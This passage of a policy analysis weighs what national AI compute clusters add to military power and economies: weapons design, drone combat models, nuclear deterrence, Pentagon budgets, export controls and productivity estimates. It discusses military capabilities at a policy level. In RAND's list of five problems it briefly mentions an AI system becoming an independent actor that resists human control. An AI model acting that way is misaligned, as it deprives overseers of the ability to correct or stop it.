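These figures alone don't support a tenfold cut. If AI eliminated the first two categories, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their costs, a two- to threefold cut. A tenfold cut would also require the third category to shrink by a factor of three to five.

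Pimpale argues that the parts are expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for research and for testing that the part is fit for use. If AI lowered those costs at every supplier, the savings would add up along the supply chain. Such savings are plausible for specialised electronics made in small numbers, but less so for propellant, metal and test launches.

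Compute can shorten the steps of a weapons programme that are done on a computer, such as comparing designs, writing control software and preparing compliance documents. If those steps took up half of a ten-year programme and AI made them ten times faster, the programme would still take five and a half years, because engineers would need the other five to build and test prototypes and set up production. Simulations can reduce the number of test flights, but engineers need some real flights to check the simulations.

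### Autonomous systems

Before any fighting starts, developers could use the cluster to train control software for drones and other autonomous weapons through enormous amounts of simulated practice. The finished software has to be small enough to run on a chip inside the weapon, because an opponent can jam the link to a distant data center.

The RAND team thinks AI will favour the side with more aircraft over the side with better ones. Its example uses Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of their number:

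**strength = quality × number²**

In the example, 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, face 950 cheaper drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. By the formula, the drones win with about 300 left.

The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. For the price of 300 J-20s, an air force could buy about 1,400 robotic fighters. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years without training flights.

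The result depends on every aircraft being able to fire at every other one. If the fight breaks up into separate duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and the jets win easily, with a strength of 2,700 (9 × 300) against the drones' 950. The drones' sensors, weapon range and ability to coordinate would decide which formula applies. Better software can help with coordination, but the drones also need long-range sensors and missiles, which would raise their price.

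A larger cluster can't build 950 aircraft either. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND team sees the change as an organisational challenge as much as a technical one. Commanders would have to accept losing many drones, and buyers would have to stop adding expensive features to each one. The team also expects senior commanders to keep setting goals and local units to keep choosing how to reach them. Front-line units know things that headquarters doesn't, and a better model at headquarters can't use that information if it never arrives.

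### RAND's five problems

The strongest general claims about AI and national power come from Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd, who identified five problems that artificial general intelligence could create:

1. A "wonder weapon" could suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that completely disables an opponent's ability to strike back by the same means.
2. Widespread military use of AI could shift the balance of power between countries.
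3. People without expert knowledge could get help in making dangerous weapons.
4. An AI system could become an independent actor that resists human control.
5. The race itself could make countries less secure, because they might act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress.

Mitre illustrated the first problem, a wonder weapon, by asking what Washington would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. Colossus 2 might now supply that number, since it could run an estimated 200,000 to 2 million instances of a large model. But to match them, each instance would still need a top programmer's judgment on long tasks. Completing an attack on a simulated network in three attempts out of ten is also very different from disabling all of a major power's cyber forces at once. Governments have reason to plan for the possibility of a wonder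 weapon, but public tests have not come close to demonstrating one.

The second problem is more likely and depends less on being first. Mitre cites historical research suggesting that adopting a new military technology matters more than inventing it. The Minab strike is a small example. The US military had adopted one of the most advanced targeting systems in the world but had not connected it to a note its own analyst had written seven years earlier.

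The third and fourth problems get worse as the model becomes more capable. RAND (2026) argues in a later paper that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A country that trains the most capable model also has the most to lose if someone steals it or if it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend.

### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

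Nuclear deterrence limits what even a very strong country can force a nuclear-armed rival to do. It depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If a lead in AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate this way, a national cluster would be far more valuable than it would be for any ordinary military mission.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't end deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that pass on the order to fire, or shoot down whatever remained. AI could help with each of these, but the defender has ways to respond to each.

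| Obstacle for the attacker | How AI could help | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites | Play recorded submarine noise, jam sensors, stay in protected waters |
| Mobile missile launchers | Search satellite images much faster | Use netting, decoys and faster vehicles |
| Missiles in flight | Separate warheads from decoys, predict their paths | Launch more missiles and decoys, from unexpected directions |
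| Command networks | Find software flaws, delay an order to retaliate | Use separate systems, deep bunkers and standing orders |

A disarming first strike succeeds only if every part of it works. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines and a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers. If these chances are independent, it will find all the submarines 60 per cent of the time, all the launchers 37 per cent of the time, and everything only about 22 per cent of the time. A single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and even if missile defences stopped 95 per cent of them, ten would get through.

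Models that search for missile launchers may also have too few examples to learn from. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue that pictures of launchers are very scarce compared with pictures of ordinary trucks, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Winter-Levy is more optimistic about the data, since China parades its launchers in public. But even a very good classifier would raise many false alarms. If it searched a million trucks for 100 launchers and mistook only one truck in a thousand for a launcher, it would produce about 1,000 of them. A better model could reduce these errors, but cheap decoys would add to them.

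Pimpale thinks cost has protected deterrence more than physics has, and that AI could remove this protection. He expects a country with a large lead to be able to afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, defence would be cheaper than attack.

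That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor's price down only to the missile's. The launch companies' accounts directly support a twofold to threefold fall, which would leave the interceptor at $3 million to $5 million. A rival with a slightly weaker model might also make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply. Pimpale's case therefore requires savings throughout the supply chain and a lead that the other side can't close by copying.

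He acknowledges that radar satellites can detect the wakes of moving submarines only in certain conditions, and that lasers need clear weather and reach about 200 metres below the surface. The first satellite in a planned American radar constellation is due to launch in 2028. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

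The two sides differ most over speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a defender to notice new satellites and interceptors in time to respond, often with simple measures that need no advanced AI. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden leap in AI could change this. Even then, an attacker would have to launch satellites and build interceptors, and a rival that noticed could add missiles or raise its alert level before the system was finished. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because new cyber capabilities need little new hardware. But command networks have many backups. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically.

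A government also couldn't rehearse a first strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The American records on Minab were wrong about a single building, even though it had not moved and commercial satellites had photographed it for years. A first strike would need correct, current information about every submarine and launcher at the same moment.

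Doubt about a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could still be dangerous. Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state might lose confidence in this ability if AI could reliably find submarines. Pimpale expects governments with this fear to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the opposite possibility, that awareness of the risks would make leaders more careful about where they use algorithms. There is very little evidence for either so far.

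## Does military AI need the largest clusters?

Sceptics of national-scale clusters cite weapons such as drones that can recognise a tank by themselves, which need a camera, a small chip and a model that fits on it. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models (LLMs). These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 data-center chip. If weapons like these decide wars, a country may gain little from owning the world's largest cluster.

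### Small models on weapons

A Jetson is enough because recognising a vehicle in a picture takes little computation. The H200 is as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so a Jetson with a fourteenth of its speed can do about 1.4e14 operations per second. If a detection model with ten million parameters needs 30 billion operations per image, and the Jetson reaches only 10 per cent of its rated speed, it could still process about 470 images a second. A drone's video camera records perhaps 30.

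Training the model also takes little computing. If an engineer shows it 100,000 labelled images 100 times each, and training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per image as use does, the run takes about 9e17 FLOP. One H100 could finish it in about 40 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation. At a minute per image, labelling the images would take one person almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

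The pictures are therefore much harder to get than the chips. An army gets them by flying drones over a battlefield and keeping the footage. An opponent can also collect them in peacetime. Gupta and Reddie cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin that can be used without a frontier cluster to train a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

### How compute became a shorthand for military power

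The "mirage" in Gupta and Reddie's title is the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that restricting access to that power is enough to prevent misuse. They trace it to the scaling laws. After researchers at Baidu and OpenAI showed that models improve predictably with size and data, training compute became a convenient single measure of how advanced a model was. Ben Buchanan, a policy scholar, then argued that compute gave the United States a more durable advantage than AI's other two inputs, data and algorithms, because advanced chips come from few places and officials can control their export.

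Gupta and Reddie accept that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research, but they object to using it as a measure of military danger. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, set a threshold of 1e26 operations for models that might threaten national security. The drone model in the example above uses about a hundred-millionth of that.

They also argue that when a weapon costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one costing millions, the side with the expensive weapons loses money in every exchange. A small model that helps a cheap munition hit its target can then matter more than a far larger general model. They consider the United States especially exposed because its forces rely on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other costly equipment. An opponent could exploit this without matching American data centers.

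The argument is strong for weapons that find and hit targets, but weaker as a case against clusters in general. Gupta and Reddie mainly ask what governments should regulate, and a FLOP threshold can miss dangerous drones even if large clusters are very useful for other work. Two of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, are large models whose Chinese developers trained them on chips that complied with American export rules. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 such chips for the model underlying R1. That is tiny next to Colossus 2, but it is still a data center, and it tells us more about how much compute a good model needs than about whether compute matters.

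Gupta and Reddie also include cyber operations among the uses that less restricted hardware can support. The 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest otherwise, at least for now, because the best models could finish long attacks that earlier ones couldn't. Gupta and Reddie write that they "do not claim that compute is irrelevant".

### Software without a budget

Headquarters can also be short of money for software even when chips are plentiful. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes this happening to the US military during the Iran war. In early June 2026, President Trump signed two directives ordering agencies to adopt AI faster. But the Pentagon buys most of its command software from the same account that funds training, maintenance and daily operations. The war had drained that account, and the Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

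The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money on 24 June, including $67.1 billion for defence. The request included $21 billion to replace munitions but nothing specifically for the AI software that the directives called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges the commercial interest, but his explanation of the accounts is convincing. Another gigawatt of data center capacity in Tennessee won't help a commander who has to choose between a software subscription and flying hours.

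### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to work out how much computing a military opponent needs. In the 1990s it restricted supercomputer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer examined the policy in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy at the Close of the 20th Century* (1998).

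They judged a threshold by two conditions. It had to be above the speed of machines that foreign buyers could get anyway, and some important defence application had to need more speed than that. To check the second condition, they listed the speed of the computers used for applications such as aircraft design, weather forecasting and nuclear weapons simulation. They found defence work that did need very fast machines. But the lowest speed a government could realistically control was rising quickly, because buyers could add processors to ordinary servers or connect many cheap computers.

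The thresholds didn't last long. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. By January 2002 the limit had risen 27-fold to 190,000, doubling about every 15 months. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with another measure.

The two conditions still work well for AI. A drone's detection model doesn't meet the second, since a single ordinary chip can train it. A model that can break into a well-defended network probably meets both, until someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good.

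Recent AI rules have changed even faster than the old ones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework to limit exports of advanced chips and trained models, and within four months it announced plans to withdraw the framework. Gupta and Reddie think such rules are easy to reverse because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. They propose testing specific weapon tasks and recording the data, metrics, conditions and hardware for each test. This would bring back something like the 1998 list, but with regular updates.

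### Chips and open models in the Chinese military

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his own version of the sceptical argument on CNN in July 2025, saying that China's military wouldn't rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Nvidia has an interest in this being true. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to sell H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a share of the revenue, and evidence of heavy military use would have made the decision harder to defend.

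Public records show that the Chinese military does use these chips. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, identified 97 individual AI chips in the military's public purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, universities and state institutes had kept buying small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. One university with military ties bought six A100s, the predecessor of the H100, to train a deep-learning model.

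These purchases are tiny, but public tenders leave out secret contracts and chips that the military uses through suppliers or cloud companies, so they are a minimum and a poor guide to the total. They suggest that Huang's statement is partly wrong, because Chinese military buyers have wanted Nvidia chips even when the supply was uncertain. He could still be right that the military doesn't depend on these chips.

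Open-weight models make small purchases of chips more useful. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. A model of that size fits on one data-center chip. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this once the parameters were public. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The tenders are evidence that military offices want such tools, but not that soldiers use them.

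A much stronger model would still need few chips to run. The parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one server could hold the model and serve a small office. Keeping a military from getting eight chips is close to impossible, but that doesn't settle whether export controls slow the development of the next model.

### What large models do for small ones

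One argument for large clusters is that small models often learn from large ones. A developer can have a large model label images, write practice scenarios or produce outputs for a small model to copy. In the drone example, a large model that could recognise the vehicles reliably might replace most of the ten months of labelling. At about 1,000 tokens per picture, labelling 100,000 pictures would take 100 million tokens, a twentieth of what Maven's users process on the top-secret network in a day.

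The need to label training images for a small model is a good reason to want a capable large one, but it does little to justify a gigawatt cluster, because the labelling would occupy a small part of one data center and an open-weight model might do it well enough. A frontier model would help most with objects that weaker models can't identify, such as a launcher under netting. People would still have to check a sample of the labels, since the small model will learn the large one's mistakes.

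The stronger argument for large clusters is that small models can't do some work at all, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Intelligence agencies also use frontier models every day, but Maven's known top-secret traffic would need at most about 40 racks of chips.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns more broadly that a shortage of compute in wartime would be catastrophic. Based on the figures above, the United States as a whole is unlikely to run short of chips for a system like Maven, because the five largest sites have enough computing power for tens of thousands of such racks. A local shortage is more plausible, because the chips on classified networks are separate from commercial ones and an opponent could attack a data center or cut the cables to it. The damage could be severe if a headquarters relied on software for target lists and no longer had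 the staff to draw them up by hand.

His warning therefore supports keeping spare capacity at several secure sites and practising without it. A single enormous cluster would do less to prevent such a shortage and would cause a larger one if it were lost.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's budget is some evidence of what it thinks it needs. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. "Sovereign" means that the government would own and control the computing instead of relying on commercial clouds (Defence Blog, *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*).

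The largest part is the $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes it as a plan to replace scattered groups of chips with supercomputers in hardened data centers at several sites, approved for highly classified work. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would serve the whole federal government, not just the military.

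Accounts differ on exactly what the $29.5 billion covers. RIA Novosti's *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, a Russian state news agency's reading of the budget papers, counts it entirely as chips and supercomputers, with another $12.3 billion for data centers and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The budget language that DefenseScoop quotes includes construction in the initiative. Either way, the sums imply a similar size:

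| What the money covers | Amount | Cost per gigawatt (Epoch AI) | Capacity it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, if it includes buildings | $29.5 billion | $38 billion | about 0.8 GW |
| AI Arsenal, if it is only hardware | $29.5 billion | $26 billion | about 1.1 GW |
| The whole infrastructure request | $46 billion | $38 billion | about 1.2 GW |

The whole request would buy roughly as much capacity as Colossus 2 has now, and probably less, because secure buildings and overseas sites cost more than commercial ones. The $29.5 billion is about 4 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. It would also arrive over more than one year, since *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the $46 billion a multi-year investment.

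The Department of War wants the money for a "strategic training core", regional computing centers next to the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world), and containers of chips that units can take into the field. Only the training core would need a large, closely connected cluster. Officials haven't published how they would divide the money among the three, so the request doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to train a frontier model of its own.

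It does show that the Pentagon expects to use far more AI than it does now. At Abilene's chip density, 1.1 gigawatts would hold about 1.4 million H100 equivalents in roughly 7,500 racks. Maven's known top-secret traffic would fill about half a per cent of those racks at most. If the load grew 14-fold every six months, as agents' token use on OpenRouter did in 2026, it would fill all of them in about a year. This is a fast scenario, since computing load usually grows more slowly than token counts.

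The same budget also supports the sceptics. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for drones, more than for AI infrastructure. Of that, $4.5 billion was for the software and interfaces that let drones work together, compared with $13.5 billion for logistics and $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems and related support for industry. The Pentagon evidently thinks the main task in autonomous weapons is building and supplying large numbers of them.

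### Data centers on military bases

The military can also offer land to companies. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Defense Secretary to identify military sites suitable for data centers. *The Soldier's Servant*, Cowan's critical essay on data centers and defence, places the order alongside earlier steps by President Biden. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases for lease. The Army asked for ideas on data centers and other upgrades and received 200 proposals from industry, according to Myers (2026) in *The Army wants to build a better data center*, and it is going ahead with data centers.

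Under a lease of this kind, the company gets land and the base gets rent or services, but the company can still own the chips and use them to serve its ordinary customers. Building inside a base's fence makes the chips easier to protect physically, but it doesn't connect them to a classified network. The leases are therefore better evidence that the military has spare land than that it needs the computing power. Their value to the armed forces will depend on how much capacity each contract reserves for military use.

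### After the November elections

The Pentagon requested all the money for the AI Arsenal in a $350 billion package that it hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service lists no money for the AI Arsenal in the regular budget request. Drones and the Golden Dome missile shield also relied mostly on reconciliation, but the regular budget request included $1 billion for drones and $0.4 billion for Golden Dome.

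The package was in trouble well before the elections. In June Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called another reconciliation bill with defence money "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). House appropriators described the plan as "risky and uncoordinated". After Democratic gains in November, McDougall judged that the bill was probably no longer viable and reported that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion (McDougall, 2026, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*).

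On 19 November, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted the committee's current chair, Mike Rogers, as saying that the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". He thought a much smaller bill to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran might still be possible.

A Senate appropriations bill would save part of the package by moving almost $69 billion of it into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities but doesn't mention money for AI infrastructure. The AI Arsenal therefore seems to have no clear source of funding for now, although Congress hasn't passed a final bill and could still fund it.

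Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if the package failed, he would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap drones. The public reports contain no similar statement about data centers. Officials may consider the computing less urgent, or they may be able to rent it from companies while they wait, which they can't do with thousands of attack drones.

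### Which missions need a frontier cluster?

A military mission's need for the largest clusters depends on whether a year-old model would do the job almost as well and whether the work would fill more than a small part of a large site.

| Mission | What mostly limits it | Compute it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a drone | Labelled images, sensors, jamming | One chip for training and a small one on the drone |
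| Coordinating many drones | Realistic simulators, radio links, number of drones | A modest cluster for simulated practice |
| Summarising reports and drafting plans | Approval, connected databases, time to check | A recent model on a few secure racks, and more if agents spread |
| Designing weapons | Physical tests, production | A strong model and many copies, plus simulation |
| Cyber operations | Reliability over many steps, access to the target | The best model available, and chips for repeated attempts |
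| Training a classified frontier model | Skilled staff, data, money | A frontier cluster |

A country could do the first two missions well without a frontier cluster. Staff work gains something from each better model, but a good open-weight model on a secure server would already provide much of the benefit. It is less clear whether weapons design needs a frontier cluster, because nobody has shown how much of an engineer's work a model can do when the result has to survive a test flight.

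Cyber operations have the strongest case for needing the largest clusters. A flaw in an opponent's software is useful only until the opponent finds and repairs it, so having the best model a few months early can matter. The armed forces need a copy of the model on a secure network and a developer willing to supply the next one, but they don't have to own the cluster that trained it. Armed forces whose country has no such developer depend on a foreign company's terms, and Anthropic's break with the Pentagon shows that even a domestic company can refuse.

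## How much could it add to an economy?

Military work would use only a small part of a gigawatt site, so most of a national cluster's chips would serve companies and their customers. The cluster could add to a country's output in three ways. Builders and suppliers earn money during construction, the owner earns rent from the chips once they run, and firms that use the models may get more done with the same staff. The construction work and the rent go to the place where the cluster stands, but firms almost anywhere can use the models.

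### The building boom

The $670 billion that American technology companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026 equals about 2 per cent of US GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It adds less than that to American output because GDP excludes imports. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the money goes on IT equipment, mostly chips and servers from Asian factories. If all that equipment were imported, the remaining spending would equal 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of GDP.

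The true figure for the United States is higher, because Nvidia and other American firms design the chips and keep much of the price. A country that designs no chips keeps little more than the spending on buildings, land and utility works, about $12 billion of the $38 billion that a gigawatt costs. It may also have to import the turbines and transformers.

Construction adds to growth only while spending rises. If a country spends 2 per cent of GDP on data centers one year and 3 per cent the next, the increase adds up to one percentage point to growth in the second year, before subtracting imports. If spending then stays at 3 per cent, the boost disappears, and if it falls back to 2 per cent, growth loses a point. Electricians wiring a data center can't wire a factory at the same time, so in a fully employed economy some of the spending displaces other investment.

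### What a cluster earns

Phillips-Robins and colleagues get their figure of nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt site by multiplying its capacity by a price. When they describe the site as running "at full capacity", they mean that all the chips are installed. They assume that customers use those chips 70 per cent of the time, at $10 per chip per hour. In May 2026 the lowest advertised price without a long contract was $10.50.

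They also allow 15 per cent extra power for cooling and other overheads, and give 90 per cent of the remainder to the AI servers, which leaves about 78 megawatts. Abilene had about 100,000 of these chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. At that rate the site would hold about 39,000 chips:

**39,000 chips × $10 × 730 hours × 0.7 ≈ $200 million a month**

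Revenue is proportional to the price, which is the least certain input. Large customers on multi-year contracts pay less than the advertised rate, and chips lose value when better ones arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think monthly revenue could fall to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips, which they expect to happen every four years. If the owner uses the chips itself, as Meta does, nobody pays rent and the revenue figure is only an estimate of what the computing is worth.

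At the full price, a site the size of Colossus 2 would earn roughly $30 billion a year, which is about 0.1 per cent of American GDP but a tenth of Finland's. Most of that money might not stay in the host country. Electricity is a large part of what such a site buys locally, but in the Carnegie model it costs less than 5 per cent of revenue, or under $1.5 billion a year. If a foreign company owns the chips, most of the rest pays for imported equipment or leaves as profit. Ireland, where foreign companies book very large profits, publishes a modified measure of national income for this reason.

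### Acemoglu's estimate

The productivity of the firms that use AI could matter far more than construction or rent, but economists disagree about its size by a factor of more than ten. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the lowest estimates in a 2024 working paper, since published as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule of growth accounting. If a tenth of an economy's costs falls by a fifth, the whole economy becomes about 2 per cent more productive. For AI, the rule becomes:

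**productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs**

The exposed share of 19.9 per cent comes from an earlier study of what language models can do. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years. The 27 per cent saving in labour cost came from early experiments with call-centre workers and writing tasks. That saving applies only to labour's 57 per cent share of costs, because AI doesn't make the buildings and machines cheaper.

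**0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007**

Total factor productivity would therefore rise by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

Acemoglu's estimate is hard to reconcile with the money going into data centers. A gain of 0.7 per cent is worth about $235 billion a year to the United States. This year's spending would buy 17.6 gigawatts of capacity, which would rent for about $420 billion a year at Carnegie's price. Developers use part of that capacity for research, and foreign customers pay for some of the rest. Even so, unless rents fall a long way, investors must be expecting a much larger gain than Acemoglu does.

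### Does a bigger model make people faster?

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments on how a model's training compute affects the time professionals need for a task. In the earlier one, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. A tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3 per cent faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

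Merali (2025) repeated the design in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from an online research platform, and about 90 per cent of applicants failed the screening. Participants revised financial reports, analysed statistical tests, compared suppliers' contracts and made slides. The average task took about 26 minutes. Merali assigned each person one of 13 models or none. An acceptable answer earned $15, and a grade of at least 5 out of 7 from an experienced professional earned $15 more.

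Using any model raised base earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, a gain of 81 per cent, and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. A model released one year later cut the time people needed by a further 8 per cent, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task.

Merali attributes 56 per cent of that yearly gain to extra training compute and the rest to better methods, but the evidence for that split is weak. Ten times the compute was associated with 6 per cent less time, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 31 per cent of the time if compute had no effect. The translators' gain was about twice as large. A reasonable estimate is that a tenfold increase in training compute saves a chatbot user between nothing and an eighth of their time.

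The result for quality should worry anyone who wants to turn a large cluster into economic output. When the models worked alone on analytical tasks, ten times the compute raised their grades by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. People using the same models averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved the weakest models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. This lost them money, because many would have earned the bonus by submitting the best models' answers unchanged.

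The experiments were limited to short tasks and a plain text chatbot. On "agentic" tasks, which involved several steps with outside tools such as spreadsheets and email, AI added $0.34 a minute to total earnings, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks. The smaller gain could be due to chance. Agents that operate such tools themselves have become common since then, so this part of the evidence is probably out of date.

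### Which input drives the answer?

Merali put the newer results into Acemoglu's formula and estimated a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over ten years. He started from the 81 per cent gain and assumed that tasks would keep taking 8 per cent less time each year, which raised the gain to 175 per cent by the fifth year. He also assumed that firms would automate all of the exposed work, because he expects the cost of running models to be negligible.

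The calculation mistakenly uses a 175 per cent productivity gain as the saving in cost, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A worker who becomes 175 per cent more productive does the same task in 36 per cent of the time, a saving of 64 per cent. With that figure the gain is about 7 per cent, not 20. It could reach about 12 per cent if the economy kept spending the same share of its income on these tasks as they became cheaper. The formula with fixed shares can't produce 20 per cent from 19.9 per cent of the work, because even free labour on all of it would save only 11 per cent of costs.

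The table shows how the gain grows as Acemoglu's inputs change. A saving of 45 per cent corresponds to the 81 per cent gain in the experiment. The last row assumes that AI can help with half of all work, roughly all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Agents have enabled AI to help with more of that work since the 2023 count, but half is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

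| Case | Work exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Larger saving per task | 19.9% | 23% | 45% | 1.2% |
| All exposed work automated | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Both changes | 19.9% | 100% | 45% | 5.1% |
| Half of all work, all automated | 50% | 100% | 45% | 13% |

The gain depends mainly on how much work AI takes over. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI takes over tasks making up about 4.6 per cent of work. That share could grow about 22-fold before it covered all work, whereas the 27 per cent saving per task could not quadruple without exceeding 100 per cent.

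If a cluster with ten times the compute cuts task time by another 6 per cent, the economy gains about 0.4 per cent when firms use AI for all the exposed work, but less than 0.1 per cent when they use it for 23 per cent of that work. Raising that share from 23 to 33 per cent with today's models would add about 0.5 per cent. On these numbers, a government would do better to help firms use the models they already have than to pay for a better one, unless the better one can do new kinds of work.

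The cost of running models also limits how much work is worth automating. It is negligible for a chatbot's answer but not for an agent that works all day. At Carnegie's price, a 100-megawatt site rents for about $270,000 an hour. If it runs 14,000 to 140,000 instances of a large model, in line with estimates for Colossus 2, each instance costs $2 to $20 an hour. That is still cheap compared with a consultant, but the cost of a finished task doubles if half the attempts fail, and checking the work adds more.

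### If compute can replace workers

Acemoglu fixes the range of tasks in advance. Epoch AI makes it depend on compute in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy with three connected parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centers and research produces effective compute.
2. Training compute determines what share of all tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available for each of them.
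3. People, digital workers and other capital produce output, and the economy invests part of it in more compute.

Growth can accelerate because output can be reinvested in compute. A country can double its stock of chips in a year, but not its workforce. As AI takes over more tasks, output depends less on the number of people and more on things that factories can make, so each round of investment can pay for a larger one. Many of the simulations therefore end in explosive growth, which economists who study AI usually define as 30 per cent a year or more.

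According to Epoch AI, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the simulation was $25 trillion, 50 times the size of the Stargate programme. The sum is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world could be investing far too little in AI.

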